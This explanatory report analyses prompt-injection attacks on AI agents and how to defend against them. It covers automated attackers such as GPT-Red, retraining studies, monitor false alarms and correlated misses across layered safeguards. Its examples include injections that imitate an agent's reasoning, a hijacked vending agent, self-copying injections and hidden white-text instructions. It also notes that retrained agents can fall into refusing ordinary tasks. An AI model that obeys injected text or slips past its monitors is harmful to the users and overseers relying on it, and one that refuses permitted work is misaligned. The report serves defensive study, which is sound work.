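Later events only partly support OpenAI's argument. OpenAI's automated attacker discovered that text imitating an agent's own reasoning could make the agent treat the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion. Such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI has since reduced this to below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But researchers outside the company found the same technique at about the same time, so OpenAI's inside access gave it little head start. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June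 2026 the security company LayerX got Atlas and several other AI browsers to bypass their guardrails.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger automated attacker called GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that the attacker trains at the same time as a varied group of defender models. In each round, software pauses a defender in the middle of a task and lets GPT-Red edit one tool result or a few ordinary files. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. It earns a reward if the attack works and changes only what a real attacker could change. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

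OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public contest in which people had attacked GPT-5.1. The company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. Some of this lead comes from GPT-Red's ability to test drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

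GPT-Red also worked outside a benchmark, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and also offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In its announcement, OpenAI highlights that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. For indirect injections, TechRepublic reports average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the related models Terra and Luna. Sol's indirect rate is about 75 times its direct rate. Both rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own tests, not probabilities of a real breach.

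Sol did worse against attacks from other sources. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, injections succeeded 19% of the time against Sol in Codex with no approver, about five times the rate in OpenAI's indirect tests. The comparison is rough because the tasks and attacks differed, but a model may well resist the attacker it trained against better than an unfamiliar one. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

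In September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found injections that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that simulated agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files, where other agents could pick it up. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against this behaviour.

### A larger haul and a weaker agent

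*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker that finds more successful injections gives the defender better training material. It compared two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which also use reinforcement learning. Each tool attacked the same agents on 560 practice tasks from AgentDyn. Against an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

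The researchers then trained fresh copies of the agent on each collection, using two methods. One was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. The other was imitation, in which the agent learned to copy what the original agent had done when there was no injection.

They tested the retrained agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks that were not used in training. One used fixed texts that imitate chat formatting. The other two were adaptive and could revise an injection about 250 times per task. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by whichever attack did best. Its last column is for an attack tool that He and colleagues built.

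| Agent and retraining method | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning** | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| **Qwen3-4B, imitation** | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning** | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, imitation** | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith collected more injections than RL-Hammer against both models, but training on them produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Only the gap between 11 and 19 is large, and even that could be due to chance. By a standard exact test, which treats the two results as independent samples, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if there were no real difference. Retraining the same model can also produce a somewhat different agent.

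The study is therefore weak evidence that training on a larger collection of attacks makes an agent worse. It is better evidence that a collection's size is a poor guide to its training value, since PISmith broke twice as many tasks on Qwen3-4B, yet training on its attacks brought no consistent benefit.

### Many rewordings of a few techniques

He and colleagues suggest that both tools kept producing the same kinds of attack. Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for each success, so once the attacker finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can get more reward by reusing that technique on the next task than by looking for another. An agent retrained on thousands of versions of that claim may learn to resist it but remain vulnerable to other techniques.

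Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these features affect the wording of the attacks. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool could satisfy its variety reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent, leaving out details of the task. Another model turned each description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar descriptions. An algorithm then built a "dictionary" of 32 basic vectors, each representing a technique, by minimising

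½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X contains the descriptions, D contains the techniques, and Γ contains the amount of each technique in each description. The first term is large when the techniques reproduce the descriptions badly. The second term is large when a description needs many techniques, and α sets the weight of this term. The result is a short list of techniques that can each account for many injections.

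The researchers then had a language model grade how fully the listed techniques explained a new injection, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. They scored the fixed chat-formatting attacks, which neither tool had produced. If a tool kept finding relevant techniques during its 250 training steps, the score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first 50 steps.

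This fits the explanation but does not prove it. He and colleagues have not compared the grader's scores with human judgement, and they do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* had earlier described the same problem, that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. It introduced a method for finding more varied attacks that still succeed, which Beutel, Xiao and colleagues applied to indirect injections in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). When OpenAI first trained attackers like GPT-Red against a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses reduced this.

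In He and colleagues' experiment, each tool attacked one unchanging model, a set-up where repetition is most likely, so their result may apply less to GPT-Red. But OpenAI's evidence of variety is mainly its researchers' own reading of the attacks and a test in which attacks found against one model often failed against others. OpenAI has not published a count of techniques. Google's method is similarly hard to assess. According to *AutoPI* (2026), its red teaming for Gemini 4 rewards new techniques, but Google has published no coverage figures.

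### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, gives the attacker an extra reward for an injection that the dictionary cannot explain. The extra reward is s × (1 − E), where s is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and E is the explanation score. A successful injection that uses a familiar technique has an E near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. Multiplying by s ensures that strange text with no effect earns no extra reward.

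PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, because otherwise the attacker could find one new technique and repeat it indefinitely. It also keeps the older techniques in the dictionary, so the attacker gains nothing by returning to them.

This attacker's score on the chat-formatting attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Part of that improvement is expected, because training rewarded the attacker using the same kind of score. The lower numbers of hijacked tasks are stronger evidence, because AgentDojo's own software checks whether an attack succeeded.

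PIPETTE also collected the most injections of the three tools, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so the study doesn't show that a small, varied collection beats a large one. But size alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the collection was only 16% larger than PISmith's, while hijacked tasks fell from 19 to 8 with the same retraining method.

The full system also retrains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest material contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves a goal the user set. In tests of this system on three models, the two adaptive attacks hijacked between zero and four of the 40 tasks. The worst result was for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The stronger attack hijacked 37 of its 40 tasks before the retraining and four afterwards.

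He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simpler attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results are therefore a stress test on known weak points and don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across all tasks. The sample is also small, so four successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%, and zero successes are compatible with a rate of 7%.

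The models had between 4 and 27 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the adaptive attacks. A stronger attacker, or one with a larger budget, might well do better. PIPETTE ran the cycle of attack and retraining only once. Nobody trained a new attacker against the hardened agent, so the study cannot show whether the retraining introduced new weaknesses. OpenAI's repeated loop is meant to find such weaknesses.

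### Work finished under attack

An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero. Retraining can push an agent toward refusal, because stopping work at the first suspicious sentence is an easy way to avoid being hijacked. After He and colleagues retrained Llama by imitation on RL-Hammer's injections, it finished 15 of 97 ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 39.

One difficulty is that the usual reward gives zero both to an agent that obeys the attacker and to one that gives up. PIPETTE therefore also scores each token the agent writes during training. A token scores higher if the agent would be more likely to write it after a note telling it to ignore the injection than after a note telling it to obey. The agent thus gets credit for steps that continue the user's work, even if it fails to finish. After this training, Llama finished 40 of the 97 ordinary tasks,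 up from 39, and Qwen3-4B finished 63, up from 60.

Scanners can also disrupt the user's task when they stop an attack. The next table shows the results of the chat-formatting attack on the Qwen3-4B agent across 420 tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 194 (46.19%) | 134 (31.90%) |
| **PromptGuard** | 1 (0.24%) | 68 (16.19%) |
| **PIGuard** | 6 (1.43%) | 130 (30.95%) |
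| **PIPETTE** | 6 (1.43%) | 244 (58.10%) |

PromptGuard stopped the most attacks of these defences, but the agent it protected finished the fewest tasks. When PromptGuard flagged a tool result, the software discarded all of it, including the information the agent needed. In the picnic example, the software would delete the caterer's entire email because of one hidden line, so the agent could not tell the manager that the caterer was waiting for a reply. PIGuard and PIPETTE stopped the same number of attacks, but the agent protected by PIPETTE finished almost twice as many tasks as the one protected by PIGuard.

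With no attack present, the agent protected by PromptGuard finished 62 of 97 tasks, slightly more than the unprotected agent, so a test on clean material would have missed the problem. An attacker could also disrupt a company's work by planting injections that the scanner is sure to catch, causing the scanner to discard the documents that contain them.

Counting finished tasks isn't enough either, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. Under the stronger adaptive attack, an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B with the rival defence SecOPD finished the user's task in 92.5% of runs but was hijacked in 30%. With PIPETTE, it finished the task in 90% of runs and was hijacked in 5%. The most useful figure is the share of runs in which the agent finished the user's task and the attack failed. He and colleagues don't report it for this test, but based on their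 results it must be between 62.5% and 70% for SecOPD and between 85% and 90% for PIPETTE.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that buyers ask vendors how many distinct techniques their tests covered and how often the hardened agent still finished its job. OpenAI's GPT-Red announcement gives neither figure. It says GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and did not become resistant to attacks simply by refusing legitimate requests, but gives no numbers to support this.

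## False alarms, misses and costs across a thousand agents

Retraining reduces the number of injections that hijack an agent, and a monitor has to catch the rest. A false-positive rate that interrupts one developer less than once a day can produce hundreds of false alarms a day for a security team overseeing a thousand agents.

### One day's alarms

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and a monitor reviews 200 actions a day from each. Of these 200,000 actions, 20 are caused by injections. The monitor has the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode's classifier in March, so it flags 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 5.7% of harmful ones. Auto mode returns its refusals to the agent, but this company sends every alarm to a person, who spends five minutes on it.

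The monitor catches about 19 of the 20 attacks. It also flags about 800 harmless actions, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. Checking the false alarms takes about 67 hours a day, the work of eight people. The table compares this with the classifier's first stage alone, which flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 1.8% of harmful ones, and with people checking every action for 30 seconds each. The last row assumes that these reviewers catch attacks as often as the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught dangerous commands.

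| | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both stages** | 18.9 of 20 | 800 | 2.3% | 68 hours |
| **First stage alone** | 19.6 of 20 | 17,000 | 0.1% | 1,418 hours |
| **People check every action** | 2.7 of 20 | Unknown | Unknown | 1,667 hours |

Using the first stage alone would catch less than one extra attack a day but take about 1,350 extra hours of work. Having people check everything would take more than 200 full-time staff, and they would miss most of the attacks.

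The company also can't shut down every agent that triggers an alarm, because about 55% of the agents will trigger at least one false alarm each day if the monitor's errors are independent.

The five minutes for a first look and the 20 attacks are both assumptions. A quicker look would reduce the hours spent but not the share of alarms that are real.

### The base rate

Axelsson made this argument about an older technology in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Intrusion detection systems search computer logs and network traffic for signs of a break-in. He used Bayes' rule, which in this case gives the share of alarms that are real: the probability of a real alarm divided by the probability of any alarm. If I is an intrusion and A is an alarm, then

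P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I)]

P(I) is the base rate, P(A|I) is the share of intrusions that cause an alarm, P(¬I) is the share of events that are harmless, and P(A|¬I) is the false-positive rate. For the fleet, this gives

0.0001 × 0.943 / (0.0001 × 0.943 + 0.9999 × 0.004) ≈ 0.023

False alarms outnumber real ones by about 42 to 1, so even a monitor that caught all 20 attacks would raise the share of real alarms only from 2.3% to 2.4%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 10,600 harmless actions.

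Axelsson illustrates the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do. Most people guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is.

Axelsson then considered a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of alarms would be real. He expected staff to have stopped caring about alarms at that rate. He thought people would tolerate at most about half of alarms being false, but he based this on research in settings such as power stations and paper mills because nobody had tested it in computer security.

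Making agents more resistant also lowers the share of alarms that are real, because fewer actions are hijacked. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. If better agents cut the fleet's hijacked actions from 20 a day to 2, the company would be much safer, but only about one alarm in 425 would be real, so staff would have even less reason to take an alarm seriously. During a large campaign with 200 hijacked actions a day, the share of real alarms would rise to 19%.

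### Alarm overload in security teams

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied one with nine staff at a US supercomputing centre. Its network monitoring tool raised 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022. The daily count ranged from 24,000 to 134,000, or at least 2,600 for each member of staff. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks.

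That percentage isn't directly comparable with the fleet's 2.3%, because one break-in can cause many alerts. In November 2021, an attacker took over one of the centre's servers through a badly configured database and used it to attack other machines, which set off more than 1,000 alerts about the same kind of login attempt. An agent that repeats a blocked action could also produce too many alerts for a security team to handle, so a company should group alarms by agent and by cause before anyone reads them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of how security teams write detection rules, found that rules caused significantly more work if they didn't limit repeated alerts or if they didn't separate successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. A monitor for agents would have the second problem if it raised an alarm for every injection that an agent reads and ignores.

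Almost half of the supercomputing centre's alerts (49%) were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected what it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate reason. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 20 security staff for *99% False Positives* (2022), who commonly believed that most so-called false positives were benign triggers. If the office manager had asked the agent to send the seating plan, an alarm about it would be a benign trigger, and a monitor that was better at recognising outgoing files would still raise that alarm.

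Despite their volume, the network tool's alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The researchers could not examine the centre's other sources of alerts, and the centre's research network is unusually open, so it may be a poor guide to an ordinary company. The study is still better evidence than a vendor's survey, because the researchers counted the alerts and compared them with the centre's own investigations.

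It is less clear whether false alarms make people worse at recognising real ones. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 participants, recruited mainly through university computing courses and mailing lists, judged 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. Both groups passed on about 85% of the real alarms to a senior analyst. But the median share of passed-on alarms that were real was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second, and the second group took about 40% longer.

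The base rate accounts for most of the fall from 80% to 33%, so the fall doesn't show that the second group judged individual alarms much worse. The first group passed on roughly 21% of its false alarms. If the second group had treated its 43 false alarms and 7 real ones the same way, about 40% of the alarms it passed on would have been real.

If the fleet's staff performed like the first group, they would forward about 16 of its 19 real alarms, along with about 165 false ones. This estimate may be too optimistic, because about 98% of the fleet's alarms are false and the staff would face them every day, while the experiment lasted an hour. The paper cites an earlier study in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails when such emails were very rare.

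Experienced staff make mistakes too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a working security centre judged real alarms from their own systems. They were right 83% of the time but could rarely justify their decisions correctly, so a manager who reviewed only their explanations would struggle to tell whether a decision was well reasoned or lucky.

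### Repeated attempts

The monitor misses about one of the 20 attacks on the fleet each day, or more than 400 a year. The company learns of a missed attack only if something other than the monitor reveals the damage.

A fixed miss rate overstates how well the defence works, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. A large fleet also makes repeated attempts easy, since an attacker can send the same email to 1,000 agents.

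Tests on real models show the same pattern, although success rises more slowly because attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model, which is now old, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

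Attack success depends on the type of task as well as the number of attempts. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against a restricted coding agent failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With extra safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. A company that runs both kinds of agent therefore needs a separate attack success rate for each.

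For this reason, NIST, the US standards agency, recommends testing each attack several times. In its early tests, the attacks' average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when researchers repeated them, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers.

In June, Willison (2026) discussed an email agent built on Opus 4.6 that had withstood 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of it. He agreed that such attacks had become much harder, but still advised against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. Even if the 6,000 attempts were independent, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as one in 2,000.

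### Cheap checks before costly ones

Monitors use computing time as well as staff time. At 8.2 seconds per check, AgentWatcher would need about 456 processor-hours a day to check the fleet's 200,000 actions, or 19 graphics processors running around the clock. If a monitor that used much less computing time ran first and sent AgentWatcher only 5.5% of the actions, those checks would need just over one processor.

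Such a system is called a cascade. The best-measured example defends against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to give forbidden help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first set of jailbreak classifiers increased the computation needed to run its models by 23.7%. The new version adds about 1%.

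*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Anthropic team achieved this. The team first built a classifier that reads the user's request and the model's answer together, because an answer about "food flavorings" may look harmless until the request shows that the words are code for dangerous chemicals. This increased the classifiers' computation by 50%. The team then added a smaller classifier, needing about a third as much computation, that checked everything first and passed about 10% on to the larger one.

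With these proportions, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computation, so making the second stage more efficient would have saved little. The team replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the numbers a model already produces while writing its answer. In the paper's example, the probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than even a small separate model.

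In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a larger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic for refusal. Nobody has shown that a prompt injection monitor can match that rate and still miss only 5.7% of attacks. If one could, the fleet would have about 100 false alarms a day instead of 800, and 16% of its alarms would be real.

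As with auto mode's two stages, an attack that gets past the first, less compute-intensive check never reaches the second. Skilled testers found jailbreaks that worked across many questions against the version with two classifiers, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts against the final version, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the first-generation system. The final version's rate is much lower, but the difference could be due to chance, since at the old rate the testers would still have found one weakness or none about 12% of the time.

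A probe also needs access to the model's internal numbers. A company that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have this access, so it must rely on the model's developer to run the probe or use a separate small model for its first stage.

### Risk tiers and samples

A company can also check some agents more closely than others. Srikumar and Nguyen contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They complain that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets instead of risk, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors.

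Suppose 100 of the fleet's 1,000 agents can move money or read customer records, and people investigate alarms only from those agents. They would need less than seven hours a day to investigate about 80 false alarms. If the attacks were spread evenly, however, people would investigate only about 2 of the 19 attacks the monitor caught. The plan works better if attackers prefer these more valuable targets. If half of the attacks were aimed at them, about 10% of the investigated alarms would be real.

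Tiering depends on someone judging each agent's risk correctly in advance. An agent that summarises meeting notes may seem harmless, but it could expose merger plans if it can also send email. A hijacked agent in a low tier might also pass an injection to one in a high tier.

Matching the level of review to the type of action avoids some of these problems. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, supports asking a person to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but says that people cannot practically review every output when many agents work in parallel. In Anthropic's autonomy study, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, the fleet would take 1,600 such actions a day. Reviewing even this small share would take 13 hours of staff time a day at 30 seconds per action, or 133 hours at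 five minutes per action.

Random sampling takes less work but catches very few attacks. Srikumar and Nguyen cite NetFlow, a system for recording network traffic that can log one packet (a small unit of data) in every 1,000. Sampling the fleet's actions at that rate would give people 200 a day to check, which is less than two hours of work. The sample would include an attack about once every 50 days, and an attack that the monitor had missed about once every two and a half years.

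Network monitoring can tolerate the gaps that sampling leaves because many attacks generate a lot of traffic, but an AI agent can send out a customer list with one tool call. Sampling is therefore better for measuring a monitor than for stopping attacks. A company could check a random sample of alarms and harmless-looking actions each week to learn whether its false-positive rate is close to the vendor's figure. To measure the miss rate, it would need a huge sample or planted test attacks.

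Sampling can also reduce the cost of storing logs, but it makes later investigations harder. If the company kept only one action in 1,000, it would probably lose the email that started an attack or the tool call that completed it. It could instead keep a short record of every action and full details only for high-risk agents and blocked actions.

### Denials instead of alarms

Auto mode avoids most of the staff time by sending the denial to the agent. The fleet's 800 false alarms would become 800 denials, and Anthropic says the agent typically has to retry once after each. The supercomputing centre similarly began handling some of its alerts automatically in 2020, for example by blocking the network address involved.

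Automatic denials still cause problems. A wrongly blocked agent may do the job in a worse way or leave part of it unfinished, and the user may never learn why. The company also doesn't learn about the 19 real attacks, because their denials are among 800 routine refusals that nobody reads.

A company can recover some of those warnings by alerting a person after three blocks in a row, as auto mode does when a user is present. If the monitor's false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur somewhere in the fleet about once every 80 days. Such runs would be more common in practice, because an agent doing unusual but legitimate work may trigger the same error repeatedly. Still, an alarm after three blocks would be far more likely to be real than one after a single denial.

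This rule misses an attack that stops after one refusal. If the monitor blocked the email agent from sending the seating plan and the agent went back to its summary, nobody would be alerted, and the caterer's message could still be in other inboxes. Software could search the denials for a shared sender. Yang and colleagues found that rare or abnormal patterns among alerts could help separate real attacks from the rest. To find a shared sender, the company has to record what each agent read before the denial, which adds to the cost of its logs.

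## Failures shared by agents and their monitors

The fleet's monitor misses 5.7% of attacks, so the company might add a second one. If the second also missed 5.7%, and its misses were unrelated to the first's, only about 0.3% of attacks would get past both. Anthropic similarly says that auto mode's input scanner and classifier "compound", because getting past both is significantly harder than getting past either alone, but it gives no joint miss rate. The gain depends on how often the two layers miss the same attacks.

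### The joint miss rate

Suppose one layer misses a share p₁ of attacks and another misses a share p₂. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the layers always miss the same attacks. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. Both layers then miss the same attack 1% of the time if ρ is 0 and 5.5% of the time if ρ is 0.5.

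The second layer still helps at that correlation, nearly halving the misses. But it misses 55% of the attacks that get past the first layer, instead of 10%.

Adding a second monitor can help little even when its misses are barely correlated with the first's. In Anthropic's tester experiment, the correlation between the people's misses and the classifier's was only about 0.09, but the people added almost nothing because they missed so much.

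The formula requires both layers to face the same attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that researchers often attack each layer separately and then combine the results, but an attacker who writes a new text for each layer may not produce one that gets past both. When layers run in sequence, the earlier ones can also change what the later ones receive. The two researchers tested a stack of seven safeguards against jailbreaks on an older open model. Combining the separate results underestimated the attack success rate in every comparison precise enough to judge. It also predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the stack refused 83%.

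### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

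The researchers also had some models grade other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A monitor could likewise miss an agent's mistake if it would have made the same one.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity between models while correcting for accuracy, since accurate models often agree simply because both are right. The measure is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is that of two independent models of the same accuracy. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. All nine judge models tested gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

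A monitor usually chooses between two answers, to allow or to block, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree. What matters for them is how often both are wrong about the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

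n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 judges and ρ = 0.39, n is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise n above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Some of the 51 may not be clear mistakes, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But a test in which the models judged which of two responses was better gave a similar result.

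*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges of paired responses, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Mixing model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors.

None of these four studies covers prompt injection, so applying their results to monitors means extrapolating from exam questions and preference tests to security. If monitors' misses were as correlated as the errors in these studies, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss between 3% and 4.5%.

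### Shared misses on real injections

The more direct evidence is mixed. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three guards from two vendors (ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2). Biswas set each guard's cut-off to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed across attack types. All three guards missed instructions in emails and tables that told the model to change the form of its output, for example by translating or encoding it. A general language model used as a judge also missed them.

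Biswas attributes this to the guards' training, which led them to respond to harmful-sounding content rather than to the presence of an instruction. The injections the guards missed worked against two small models about as often as the ones they caught. An unwanted translation is much less serious than a data theft, but the result shows that buying a guard from a second vendor doesn't guarantee that it will catch what the first one misses.

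The results are more encouraging for a model that monitors a copy of itself. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on the same web pages, once as agents doing a user's task and once as monitors deciding whether the page contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection as an agent, it recognised that injection as a monitor. The team includes staff of Perplexity, which runs a browser agent.

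The paper's accuracy figures imply that the 15 models recognised about 79% of all injections on average, so an injection that had hijacked a model was only slightly harder for that model to recognise than a typical one. The comparison is rough, because the 74% figure gives more weight to models that were hijacked often. But it suggests that a model asked directly about a page can recognise an attack that it would obey while working.

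Claude Sonnet 5 recognised about 98% of the injections but wrongly flagged 21% of the clean pages. In the remaining 26% of cases, the model both obeyed the injection and failed to recognise it.

Chen and colleagues then let an automated attacker revise its injections up to 64 times against each of seven agents, on 1,024 tasks. It succeeded against all seven on 284 tasks. If the agents' weaknesses were independent, we would expect about 127 such tasks, given the attacker's success rate against each agent. The attacker hijacked Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, on about 314 tasks, and on roughly nine in ten of those it also hijacked the other six.

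The attacker wrote different text for each agent, so this doesn't show that one injection would work on all of them. Some tasks were easier to attack than others. Attempts to make Sonnet 5 give a false answer succeeded 41% of the time, but attempts to make it change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded only 8% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise found that the difficulty of each forbidden request accounted for most of the overlap between their safeguards. Whatever the cause, attacks that are easy against one agent will often be easy against its replacement.

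### What the monitor reads

An agent and its monitor can also fail together if the monitor receives everything the agent has read, including the attacker's text. A monitor that is a general language model may follow instructions in that text, though Biswas notes that this risk does not apply to small guards that only produce a score. Codex's reviewer gets more context but is exposed to this risk, while auto mode's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

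But a monitor with a narrow view may not see the reason for an action. Suppose the office manager tells the email agent to send the caterer whatever she needs for the picnic, and the agent sends the seating plan. A monitor that can read the caterer's email could discover that it asked for the plan in white text on a white background. A monitor that receives only the manager's message and the tool call would see a document going to the person the manager named, and would probably allow it.

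Anthropic suggests that monitors that see different information can complement each other. One that judges only actions can stop a model that hides its reasoning, and one that reads the reasoning can stop a harmful plan whose individual actions look innocent. In the picnic case, a company could have one monitor read the email without knowing the task, and another judge the tool call without reading the email. An attacker would then have to deceive two monitors with different inputs, though neither monitor would have all the information.

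The format of a page changes what a monitor catches. Chen and colleagues presented each page as HTML, as simplified text called Markdown, and as an accessibility tree, the outline that browsers prepare for screen readers. Every version contained the whole injection. OpenAI's small GPT-OSS 20B model caught 74% of the injections in its best single format and 88% when an alarm on any of the three versions counted as a catch.

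This combined check may provide a second opinion without a second model, but it triples the amount of text the monitor must read, and each format adds its own false alarms. GPT-OSS wrongly flagged 35% of clean pages when reading the accessibility tree alone, so the combined check must have wrongly flagged at least that many. It is more practical to test a monitor on the format the agent will read.

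### One monitor for the whole fleet

If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 agents that share a monitor, the monitor will usually stop all 1,000 copies or none, because it tends to classify identical emails the same way. A 5.7% miss rate therefore doesn't mean that an attack always gets through to 57 of the agents.

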